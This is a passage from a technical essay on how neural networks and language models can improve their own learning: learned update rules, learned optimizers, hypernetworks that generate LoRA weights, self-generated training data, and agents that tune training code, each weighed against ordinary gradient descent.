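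The MATH-500 results seem slightly more favorable to compounding, because the highest score rose from 24.7% in runs from the original model to 32.2% in the continued runs. The last 6.8 points came from changing two numbers. But the continued runs also had more rounds in which to reach a high score by chance. Of the three runs Ling and colleagues had chosen in advance, one gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. Across all 12 of the eight-round runs, the edits the program kept did not change validation accuracy on average.

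The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting compounding. The edits mostly stopped the model from looping in its thinking mode, but the editor worked with thinking turned off, where looping is much less of a problem. Syed had found that Astra's repair of the same fault did not help when thinking was off. So we have little reason to expect that these edits would improve the editor, even if they greatly improved the solver.

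The 27-billion-weight model is a better candidate because it edits with thinking turned on and its edits help it finish long reasoning, so an edited version might run slightly better editing sessions than the original. Researchers could test this by giving both versions the same starting weights to edit and comparing the results over many sessions.

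## Networks trained to update their own weights

The language models in the last two sections edited weights by reasoning about them, whereas the learned update rules in the first section come from training. Such a rule can make a useful update in a fraction of a second where gradient descent takes minutes, but learning the rule requires a slower process, usually gradient descent.

### A network with its own weights as input

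The idea is more than thirty years old. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, described a network that could read and change every one of its weights while it ran. Each connection has a binary address, so 1,000 connections need addresses of ten bits. One group of output units picks the address of a connection to read, and at the next step a special input unit receives its weight. Another group picks a connection to change, and a separate output, Δ, sets the size of the change:

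new weight = old weight + Δ × g(squared distance between the weight's address and the chosen address)

The function g is 1 when the addresses match and nearly zero otherwise, so only one weight changes. The network also receives its latest errors as input. The connections that pick addresses have addresses too, so the network can change how it changes itself.

A network with random weights would not change itself in useful ways. Schmidhuber therefore derived the gradient of the total error over a whole sequence of inputs with respect to the weights at the start of the sequence. Gradient descent uses it to adjust those starting weights so that the network's own changes lower the total error. Those changes need not resemble gradient descent, but the gradient descent rule that trains the starting weights has to stay fixed because, as Schmidhuber wrote, "There is no way of making everything adaptive".

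The method needs a lot of memory and computation. For n connections, it stores about n² numbers and takes about n² log n operations per step. That is manageable for 1,000 connections, but a model with 800 million weights would require storing about 6 × 10^17 numbers. Schmidhuber also expected gradient descent to get stuck often, and he ran no experiments. The paper shows that such a network is possible in principle, but not that it learns quickly.

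Schmidhuber also compared the network with people, who can't set their own synapses. The network can address any of its weights, but only by learning to use signals that happen to correspond to them, without any concept of a weight.

### A matrix that edits itself

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by changing a whole matrix W at once instead of one weight at a time. For each input x, the layer computes

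(y, k, q, β) = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

W′ = W + σ(β) (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ

The first line multiplies the matrix by the input and splits the result into the layer's output y, a key k, a query q and a number β. The function φ makes every entry of a list positive and scales the entries to add up to 1. The key determines which part of the matrix changes. The matrix's current response to the key is v̄, and its response to the query is v. The last line moves the response to the key towards v by an amount set by σ(β), which lies between 0 and 1.

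Suppose φ(k) is very nearly (1, 0), φ(q) is very nearly (0, 1), and two of the rows of W are (2, 6) and (4, 0). For these rows, the response to the key is the first column, (2, 4), and the response to the query is the second column, (6, 0). If σ(β) is 0.5, the update moves the first column halfway to the second, making it (4, 2). The changed matrix then processes the next input, producing a different key, query and step size than the old matrix would have.

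None of the four lines measures an error. When a task comes with correct answers, they are part of the input, and the matrix must already be able to turn them into useful changes to its own weights. Gradient descent gives it this ability in advance by adjusting the initial values of W, the only weights in the layer that gradient descent trains.

Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on image classification with five classes and either one or five examples of each. They compared it with MAML, which finds starting weights that ordinary gradient steps can improve quickly, and with DeltaNet, in which a fixed set of weights chooses the updates to a second set. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, where guessing would score 20%.

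| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| DeltaNet | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| Self-referential matrix | 47.0% | 61.4% |

Self-reference brought no advantage here, but it helped a little when the task changed partway through, from handwritten characters to photographs. The self-referential matrix averaged 53.3% on the photographs, compared with 50.4% for DeltaNet, perhaps because it could also adjust how it adapted. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later replaced attention in a transformer with the same kind of matrix, to help it learn tasks one after another.

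### A learned rule with an early lead

*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2021) makes the best-known claim that a learned rule can outpace gradient descent. Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced each weight of a network with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks share roughly 2,400 parameters, but each has its own memory, and together these differing memories hold about 257,200 numbers. The tiny networks pass messages forward from the image and backward from the error at the output. They learn by changing their memories, without calculating a gradient.

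Evolution strategies, the gradient-free method described earlier, found the shared parameters. The search favored parameters that let the network make few errors on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset when the images arrived one at a time and all the memories started random. The network had too few shared parameters to store the answers to particular images, so it had to acquire a general way of learning.

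Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the learned rule with gradient descent and Adam, which also learned from one image at a time and had tuned step sizes. They measured the share of images so far that each method had classified correctly on first sight. Over the first 2,000 images, the learned rule was clearly ahead on MNIST. It also learned well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that hadn't been used in the search. In another test, each digit image appeared twice in a row. The learned rule almost always classified the second showing correctly, while Adam made many mistakes and didn't adapt within the test's 20 images.

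The learned rule's advantage came mostly early in training. A running average includes early mistakes, so a fast start helps the score even after a slower method has caught up. On several other datasets, the rule did about as well as gradient descent, apart from a small early lead. It also stopped improving too soon, and didn't match gradient descent with large batches and plenty of data. The rule saved examples, but each tiny network held 16 numbers, so an update took on the order of 16², or 256, times as much computation per weight as ordinary backpropagation.

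Later work kept the goal but moved away from this design. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes a version for reinforcement learning, then ordinary transformers that learn general learning methods, and finally language models that carry out research. According to the thesis, most systems trained to learn from a few examples are very efficient on problems like those they were trained on, but generalize poorly to significantly different ones.

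### Learned optimizers still need gradients

A more cautious approach is to keep backpropagation and learn only the formula that turns gradients into weight changes. A learned optimizer is a small network that takes each weight's gradient and some running statistics and outputs the weight's update, replacing Adam. It can reduce the number of training steps, but each step still requires a backward pass.

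The most ambitious attempt was VeLO, which its developers trained on thousands of tasks in 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that this took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a processor for neural networks), about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide range of tasks but failed on models with more than 600 million weights. *PyLO* (2025) later found it competitive with Adam on runs of 150,000 steps. Another learned optimizer, µLO, went wrong early in the same runs, which *PyLO* attributes to the short runs used to train µLO.

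Moudgil and colleagues trained their own optimizer, Celo2, for only 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. It could then train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger, and was competitive there with well-tuned versions of Adam and Muon. On a large image-classification task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

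Celo2 achieves this success partly by leaving less to be learned. It uses a processing step from Muon, scales its updates to a standard size, and relies on the user to choose the step size, which Moudgil and colleagues did by trying seven values. Its results may also be unusually good for a learned optimizer. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that its own learned optimizers, which were also trained on four tiny image tasks, generalized less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

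### Weights that change while the model reads

Some models continue to update part of themselves as they process a text, an approach often called test-time training. DeltaNet shows how it works. For each token, the trained weights produce a key k, a value v and a step size β. The layer then updates a memory matrix M:

M′ = M + β (v − Mk) kᵀ

This update is a step of gradient descent on half the squared distance between v and Mk. The gradient of that loss with respect to M is −(v − Mk)kᵀ, and subtracting β times the gradient from M gives the formula above. Computing the gradient takes little compute because it involves only one matrix and a simple loss, with no backward pass through the rest of the model. As in ROME, the matrix serves as a lookup table, but here the model adds entries as it reads. The linear-attention layers that Qwen edited in itself belong to the same family, so Qwen already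 rewrites a small set of temporary weights at every token.

Titans, an architecture Google researchers introduced around the start of 2025, uses a small multi-layer network as its memory instead of a matrix. The memory changes more when it predicts a new input badly, and old entries gradually fade. Nested Learning, a later proposal from the same group, treats a model and its optimizer as a set of learning problems that update at different speeds. Its demonstration model, Hope, modifies part of its own update process, much as Schmidhuber had proposed.

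These models learn quickly from what they read, but ordinary training has already determined what they store and how strongly. The temporary weights normally reset with each new text, so they are closer to a working memory than to lasting changes in what the model can do.

### Generating weights from a document

A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, can make changes that last. It usually generates a LoRA, which leaves a large matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones, B and A:

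W′ = W + αBA

If W has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it holds 18 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold only 88,000, which is few enough for another network to produce at once.

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork to generate a LoRA from a written description of a task. For nine tasks it had been trained on, the generated LoRAs matched ones made by ordinary training. The hypernetwork could also generate useful LoRAs for new tasks, and the conference poster reports that these improved as the number of training tasks increased.

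The same group's newer system, *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), generates a LoRA from a whole document. Its hypernetwork has 309 million weights and takes as input the hidden states that a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, computes for the document. With the resulting LoRA, Gemma can answer questions about the document without seeing it again. The gradient-based alternative is context distillation, in which one copy of the model answers questions with the document in its prompt and another copy is trained to give the same answers without the document. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on millions of texts so that a single forward pass would have roughly the same effect as context distillation.

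The hypernetwork learned from the changed model's answers, not from examples of correct weights. This avoids a problem that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change a network's behavior, so many different lists of weights can be equally correct, and a generator that had to copy one of them would be learning arbitrary details.

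The table compares the methods on four tests of answering questions about documents. A score of 100 would equal Gemma's score with the document, shortened if necessary, in its prompt. The time per update is in brackets.

| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the actual test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages) | 86.6 (0.09 s) | 65.0 (631 s) | 98.8 (9 s) |
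| 2WikiMultihopQA | 85.7 (0.2 s) | 74.5 (465 s) | 90.1 (40 s) |
| MultiFieldQA | 48.1 (0.2 s) | 52.8 (431 s) | 104.1 (42 s) |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 53.4 (0.2 s) | 48.0 (410 s) | 94.5 (41 s) |

On SQuAD, the hypernetwork was over 7,000 times as fast as distillation on 100 generated questions and scored much higher. The last column mainly shows how much a LoRA could achieve, since a user seldom knows in advance which question will come up. But gradient training in the middle column was limited to a small number of questions, and its SQuAD score was still rising, from 50.6 with 20 questions to 65.0 with 100. Charakorn and colleagues expect that hundreds or thousands of questions would take it past the hypernetwork. On MultiFieldQA, gradient training was already ahead with 25 questions. The hypernetwork is therefore much faster, but the quality of its updates varies. On two of the four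 tests, the model kept only about half of its performance with the document in context.

Researchers have since extended the method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the LoRA weights for all layers together instead of layer by layer. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions for AI agents into LoRAs, and *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) generates several alternative LoRAs from a single question. Keeping a separate LoRA for every document becomes impractical when documents keep arriving, so *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines them before the final stage of generating the weights, which worked better than merging the finished weights.

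### When the preparation pays for itself

*Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) argues that generated weights often match fine-tuning while reducing the cost of adaptation "by orders of magnitude". The table supports the second half of that claim, but the cost of adaptation leaves out the training of the generator. Sakana AI, the company behind both systems, explains in *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* that it pays the training cost once so that every later update is cheap. Researchers call this amortization. For n updates, it saves computation only if

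preparation cost + n × cost per learned update < n × cost per gradient run

or, after rearranging,

n > preparation cost / (cost per gradient run − cost per learned update)

Charakorn and colleagues trained the main Doc-to-LoRA network for 100,000 steps on eight processors, with more than 200,000 tokens of documents in each step. They give the length of the training in steps, not hours, so suppose it took a week. That would be 8 × 7 × 24 = 1,344 processor-hours, or about 4.8 million processor-seconds. On SQuAD, a gradient run on 100 questions takes 631 seconds and a learned update 0.09 seconds, so the hypernetwork breaks even after

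4,838,400 / (631.10 − 0.09) ≈ 7,700 documents

If training took a month, the number would be about four times as high. A company with a large archive would easily exceed either figure. A person with a few hundred documents would do better to run gradient descent on each.

The estimate is sensitive to the gradient method used for comparison. A method that distilled a document in 9 seconds would raise the break-even point to more than 500,000 documents. But the 631-second run scored lower than the hypernetwork, and a run long enough to match the hypernetwork's score would lower the break-even point. The preparation also includes having a language model with 12 billion weights write questions about the training texts. The paper counts about 3.2 million texts, while the conference poster for Doc-to-LoRA gives 20 million.

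The contrast is even greater for learned optimizers. If each saved 10% of the computation in every training run, Celo2 would make up for the 4.5 hours it took to train after 45 hours of training other models. VeLO would need 40,000 TPU-months, equivalent to training GPT-3 about a hundred times, and it doesn't work on models as large as GPT-3.

*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that choose the settings for training runs. Its agents practise on experiments that use little compute, and after a small number of full-scale experiments the practice has saved as much compute as it used. That number is smaller when a full-scale experiment uses much more compute than a practice one, which is a good reason to practise on small models if the lessons carry over to larger ones.

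In most of these systems, gradient descent found the fast rule. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's rule and Celo2 came from forms of evolution strategies, which also involved a long search guided by scores. None of the rules came from a network that inspected its weights and worked out how to improve them. Learned rules can make updates much faster than gradient descent, but they still depend on credit assignment, most of which happens earlier, during the search for the rule.

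### Tasks the rule was not prepared for

Backpropagation calculates the gradient of whatever loss it is given, however unusual the task. A learned update rule may not work on every task, because it depends on the tasks its designers chose to train it on. If a new task differs too much from those, the rule's updates may be useless or harmful, and its output doesn't indicate when this happens.

Doc-to-LoRA generalizes surprisingly well in some ways. In a simplified experiment, Charakorn and colleagues trained a version to store a four-digit number hidden in up to 256 tokens of filler text. It could recover such numbers almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens. They trained another version only on text, using hidden states from a model that can also process images. When they gave this version photographs, its weight updates let Gemma, which can't process images, name the right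 one of ten classes 75% of the time.

But the hypernetwork's updates made Gemma worse at answering unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in place of a document, then tested Gemma on unrelated questions from SQuAD. Gemma's score fell from 0.201 to 0.096, although an ideal update would have changed almost nothing. With distillation, the score was 0.211. When the input was a chapter from an unrelated book, the hypernetwork's update lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.126. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to make updates as if every question would concern the document, because that was always true in training. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data.

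Yang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. They found that LoRAs generated from different documents point in similar directions, while those from ordinary fine-tuning have almost nothing in common. The shared part may be a general instruction to answer from the document, which would make answers worse when the document is irrelevant. Nobody seems to have tested this.

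More varied practice usually helps, but it makes preparation take more computation. The network that stored hidden numbers took only about three hours to train on one processor, but could do only that task. One way to avoid this tradeoff is to use a learned rule for a fast first attempt, test the result, and run gradient descent if it fails. If a few questions are enough to expose a bad update, the test takes much less computation than a full gradient run.

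### Learning without changing any weights

Language models can learn even faster from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A model given "2 → 5, 4 → 9, 7 →" can work out the rule and answer 15 without any change to its weights. What it learns is held in its hidden states and is lost when the conversation ends.

In a simple case, in-context learning is the same calculation as a step of gradient descent. Suppose the model has to predict y as w times x, starting from w = 0. For half the squared error, one gradient step of size η on the examples gives w = η × (sum of xᵢyᵢ), so the prediction for a new x is

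prediction = η × (sum of yᵢ × xᵢ × x)

A linear-attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies the new input x by each earlier input xᵢ and uses the products to weight the answers yᵢ. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and η is 0.2, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for x = 3. Attention adds 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, multiplies the total by 0.2, and also gets 6. The layer's weights haven't changed, but its output is the same as if a weight had gone from 0 to 2.

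The essay *Towards Self-Editing Models* describes two studies of transformers that simulate gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) showed that transformers can fit linear models by gradient descent or with a formula that gives the solution in one step. In a 2023 study from Sanjeev Arora's group, a single forward pass of a large transformer simulated the forward pass, backward pass and update of a smaller one. Both studies show what transformers can do, but leave open whether a language model does anything like gradient descent when it reads an ordinary prompt. According to the essay, a model simulating gradient descent in this way can update only a small part of itself at each step.

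In-context learning also has to be acquired through training. In Kirsch's experiments, transformers trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on more tasks began to recognize which one they were facing, and only those trained on a very wide range learned tasks unlike any they had seen. The size of the model's memory also mattered. Users of a language model don't have to repeat this preparation, because the original training has already covered it.

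For a single document, in-context learning is hard to beat. Doc-to-LoRA's scores, given as percentages of what Gemma achieves with in-context learning, are all below 100. The main advantage of putting the document into the weights is that it saves memory. To answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, Gemma needs more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory with the text in its prompt, but less than 50 megabytes with a generated LoRA. The two methods can also work together, and on two of the three tests with long documents, Gemma did slightly better with both than with the text alone.

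## Changing the training data, the optimizer or the code instead of the weights

Goedecke expects language models to help AI research by improving training, even though they can change weights directly. The model would choose the training text, the settings or the training code, and gradient descent would still set the weights. He compares this to programming, where people can edit machine code by hand but nearly always write source code and let a compiler translate it.

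A model that changes its training data, optimizer or code leaves most of the credit assignment to gradient descent, which does it with little computation. The model doesn't have to locate a fact or a fault in the network, or work out how to express a correction in the network's internal format. To improve the step size, for instance, it only has to find one number, whether the network has two weights or 27 billion.

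A smaller credit assignment problem remains. If a network scores higher after training on new text with a new step size, the score alone doesn't show which change helped. Researchers rarely compute gradients for such choices, so a model usually has to try them out, and each trial takes a training run instead of a few forward passes. Learning by changing the data, optimizer or code can therefore be fast only if the trials are short, there are few choices, or the model is good at guessing which changes will help.

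### A model that writes its own training text

The essay *Towards Self-Editing Models* describes the goal of a model that edits itself without an outside optimizer, like a Python script that rewrites its own source file after each run. SEAL, which the essay's author later helped build, is less ambitious and keeps the optimizer. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later without the passage in its prompt.

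The model first reads the passage and writes a list of its implications. The program then trains a LoRA on this text and asks the changed model the questions. To teach the model to write better lists, Zweiger and colleagues had it write five for each of 50 passages, and trained and tested the model three times on each list. They kept the best list for each passage and trained the model to write more like those. They went through this whole process twice. SEAL therefore uses gradient descent both to put the passage into the weights and to make the model better at writing training text.

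The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about new passages after it learned them one at a time and after it learned 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained writer | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

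For single passages, about half of the improvement over the passage alone came from writing implications at all, and half from learning to write better ones. But changing the instructions worked as well as this training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before this training, to rewrite the passage in several ways, accuracy was 49.4%, and when they asked for a long list of implications it was 49.3%. SEAL's training probably taught the model, in part, to write more. Training still helped when it started from these better instructions, raising accuracy to 55.6% with the rewriting instructions but only to 51.8% with the long-list ones.

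Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds because scoring it required training and testing a model. A round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end processors. Each practice passage also needed questions with reference answers. SEAL also keeps gradient descent's tendency to forget. As the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A model with a billion weights chose which extra examples to generate, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids, and picked settings such as the step size, rather than writing text. After training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles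 when it was given the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

That is a large gain on a small and favorable test. It covers 40 attempts at eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because one configuration designed by people could solve them all. SEAL may therefore have learned a single good setting instead of adapting to each puzzle. Apart from the step size and the number of passes through the data, it also had only five either-or decisions to make, which allow 32 combinations.

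### More freedom, and practice without a teacher

SEAL's designers wrote the instruction that told the model what sort of text to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote that instruction itself and chose the training settings. It did about as well as it did with SEAL's instruction asking for implications. It did better when it could see a record of the best and worst earlier instructions, but it peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% that SEAL's rewriting instruction reached under the same conditions. The record started with four instructions written by people, so the model had good examples to build on. Its own instructions soon became very similar to one another, which left little to select from.

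A model can also write its own exercises. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights wrote programming-style tasks, an interpreter ran code to produce the correct answers, and the model trained on the results. The measured gain in early versions of the experiment came mainly from the model adapting to the format of the tests, and most of it disappeared when the researchers asked the same questions in a neutral format.

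A later version did better. The researchers used 889 problems that the original model could not answer, and ran the process from the start three times. After three generations, the three models answered 67, 83 and 59 of them. The models did learn from tasks they wrote themselves, but they still failed on more than 90% of the problems. The training method also mattered. Three variants that used other methods, including reinforcement learning at two strengths, answered only 4 to 21 problems after three rounds.

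A model that learns from its own exercises is like a person choosing what to practice, but someone or something still has to check the answers. The interpreter is essential here because it gives the correct answers, and the model's own may be wrong.

### Teaching a procedure by describing it

Suppose the training text contains the Python code for an invented function called Snurg, but no example of its use. A person who had memorized the code could work out what Snurg returns for 7. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can do the same without the code in its prompt.

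Training on the code alone taught the models very little about running it. So Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage, in which the model saw 100 functions, each with its code and 30 worked examples. In the second stage, it saw only the code of 100 new functions. After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right answer 37% of the time for functions it had never seen in use. It scored far lower after either stage alone.

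One description in the second stage taught the model as much as up to 100 worked examples of the same function. As with the learned update rules in the previous section, this efficiency depends on preparation, since the first stage used about 3,000 worked examples. The model was also less reliable than when it had the code in its prompt. But models could sometimes carry out a combination of two functions they had learned separately, and in another test they wrote sentences that followed artificial grammars they knew only from the rules.

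Descriptions can also correct for unrepresentative examples. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o some new ciphers, in which a shift value determines how far each letter moves along the alphabet. The model did worse on less common shifts when it was trained on worked examples that mostly used a few common ones. Training on the code for the ciphers made its performance more even across shifts, and training on both the code and the skewed examples worked best.

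This method does through training what GPT-6 Astra did by hand when it wrote the rules of a game into a network's weights. The rule is given as text, and gradient descent finds the weights to encode it. A model that had diagnosed its own mistakes could in principle write the corrections and train on them. Cook and colleagues didn't test that, since they prepared all the instructions themselves.

### Faster arithmetic

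Another way to speed up learning is to run the same calculation faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the most promising ones become starting points for further proposals. One of its targets was a kernel, a short program that carries out one heavy operation on the processor, in this case multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

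The gap between the two numbers follows from how little of the training time the kernel took up. If it took a share s of the total, then making it 1.23 times as fast saves

s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × s

For this to equal 1%, s must be about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Still, 1% is impressive because the model was a leading company's main product and the kernel already used expert-designed rules. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%, and cut the engineering work on a kernel from weeks to days.

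Much larger speed-ups usually start from weaker baselines. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, reports kernels 1.2 to 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. It describes its results as only "competitive" with kernels that experts wrote by hand. Google Cloud reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of its models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

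Kernel improvements make gradient descent faster, and therefore harder for any rival method to beat, but they don't change what a network learns from an example.

### Agents that tune training code

Many of the 2026 experiments build on autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model changes the code that trains a small network, the program trains the network for up to five minutes, and the change stays if the result is better. Karpathy applied it to nanochat, his own code for training a small chatbot, which he had already spent a long time tuning. According to Data Science Dojo, the language model ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

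That is 11% less time than a good baseline took. The agent found the changes on a network with 12 layers, and gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that they carried over to one with 24, though Fortune (2026) notes that the larger network was still fairly small. The search also takes computation. If all 700 experiments lasted five minutes, they took 58 hours. At 0.22 hours saved per run, it would take about 265 training runs on the same hardware to save that much time, without counting the agent's own computation.

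The size of such gains depends heavily on the starting point. Fortune also reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19% improvement on an internal model from 37 experiments. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents raised a 12-layer nanochat model's score on a set of language tests from 0.1618 to 0.2244 with the same 90 minutes of training. Part of the gain came from replacing a type of attention that ran slowly on the researchers' processors, which left time to train on more text. That part of the gain would not be available on a machine without the problem.

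Many of the agents' lessons also apply only to a particular setup. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) lists 31 insights an agent gained from tuning a network with about 81 million weights. For example, the agent found that nine layers work better than eight or ten at the network's width, and that more steps are better than a larger model "for this compute budget". Someone with ten times the compute would have to search again for the best settings.

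Another problem is that results depend partly on luck. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had to train the best possible network with under 100 million weights in 20 minutes, measured in bits per byte (lower means better text prediction). Five searches with the same model and instructions ended between 0.964 and 1.020, while a simple loop that kept whatever helped reached 1.020. The spread among the five searches was therefore as large as the best one's lead over the loop. None did worse than the loop, which suggests a real advantage, but one search is not enough to measure it.

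The cost of trials becomes a serious obstacle with larger networks. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use reinforcement learning to make Qwen3.8-27B better at proposing changes to training. Testing one proposal on a network with 486 million weights takes about 45 processor-hours. They calculate that a standard reinforcement learning run needs 25,600 tests, which would cost more than $16 million.

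They therefore had GPT-6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, predict the result of each proposal from records of real experiments. At three points they ran the proposals with the best predictions and added the measured results to the records. This let them train on about 24,600 proposals with only 200 real runs. On new tasks with ordinary language models, the share of proposals that made the network worse fell from 70.4% to 39.2% after training. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals made it worse 52.5% of the time. When given 300 past experiments, GPT-6 Sol lowered that share to 29.6%, but its average gain was only about a third of the trained model's.

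The experiment also shows the risk of relying on predictions without checking them. In a version that never added new results, the predictor at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by the end it was right only 37% of the time. Training had steered the model towards proposals that the predictor overrated. One of them, a change to nanochat's optimizer, did harm even though the predictor had rated it as an improvement. A model that edits its own weights based on its own predictions would run the same risk.

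### Why better optimizers lose their lead

Measuring any speed-up from an agent requires a fair baseline, and research on optimizers shows that this is hard to provide. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on networks of four sizes, with careful tuning for each. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for networks with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast for those with 1.2 billion.

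Poor tuning of the older method explains part of the difference between claims and results. In the two-weight network, one gradient descent step of size 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.189. A "new" optimizer that is just gradient descent with a step size of 0.015 would reduce it to 0.088 and look more than twice as good, but the advantage would vanish if the old method also used 0.015. Real optimizers have several such settings, and researchers naturally spend more time tuning those of the method they are proposing.

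Stopping a comparison early can also make the worse optimizer look better. Developers normally shrink the step size towards the end of training, and the loss then often falls quickly, because smaller steps average out more of the noise. An optimizer that is behind halfway through may benefit more from this and finish ahead. Wen and colleagues found that rankings can flip this way, so a comparison has to run to the end, which is a problem for agents because they need short trials.

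*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found similar problems. With proper tuning, AdamW overtook SOAP on a network with 583 million weights. Some optimizers that use only the sign of each weight's update did well on small networks with large batches, but lost their advantage on larger networks. SOAP also slowed down the most as networks grew, so training in fewer steps does not necessarily take less time. But two newer optimizers, MARS and AdEMAMix, kept a large lead over the others at 720 million weights.

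These studies show that the advantage shrinks with size, but they are less clear about why. One likely reason is that people choose and tune new methods on small networks, where experiments are quick, and so favor methods that work at that size. The same applies to AI agents that search for new methods. The 11% that Karpathy's agent saved is about as large as the advantage Muon still had over AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and it may not hold at the size of a leading model.

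Agents might still find a better learning algorithm rather than just better settings. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which a search over update rules found reinforcement learning algorithms that outperformed human-designed ones. Such a rule would need the same tests, against tuned alternatives, with full-length training and at several network sizes.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

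Some systems improve their own programs without training a network. Cheong and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, which rewrite the scaffold around a frozen language model, meaning its prompts, tools and the code that connects them. Both systems keep an archive of versions and build on the ones that score well.

An agent that starts running tests before it submits a program will solve more tasks with the same weights, because it makes better use of what the model already knows. This can even make the agent better at improving itself, since that is also a programming task. But the model doesn't learn any faster from an example, and its ability to suggest improvements may eventually limit the whole process. ThetaEvolve, which Cheong and colleagues also discuss, uses reinforcement learning to update the model during the search, which requires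 gradient descent again.

### Whether the gains multiply

Improvements to training multiply when they affect different parts of the process and still work at larger sizes, but a search confined to one setup soon slows down. The best evidence that improvements multiply comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 over 21 records, each on average about 1.14 times as fast as the one before. The gains from the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found also added up.

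For progress to accelerate, a better model would also have to find better improvements. *AlphaLab* offers some evidence that it does. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the search, the best network reached 0.758 bits per byte, compared with 0.869 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.970 for GPT-5.2. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is almost four times the spread between repeated searches. This is more encouraging than the self-editing experiments, in which a better solver was not noticeably a better editor. Lin and colleagues also found that their trained model gave better advice than GPT-6 Sol about a family of networks that their model had not seen in training.

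AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on. If ten generations of models each saved another 1% of training time, the total saving would be under 10%, and reaching even that would require each generation to find something new to improve. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save only about 0.8%, because the kernel would by then take up a smaller share of training time.

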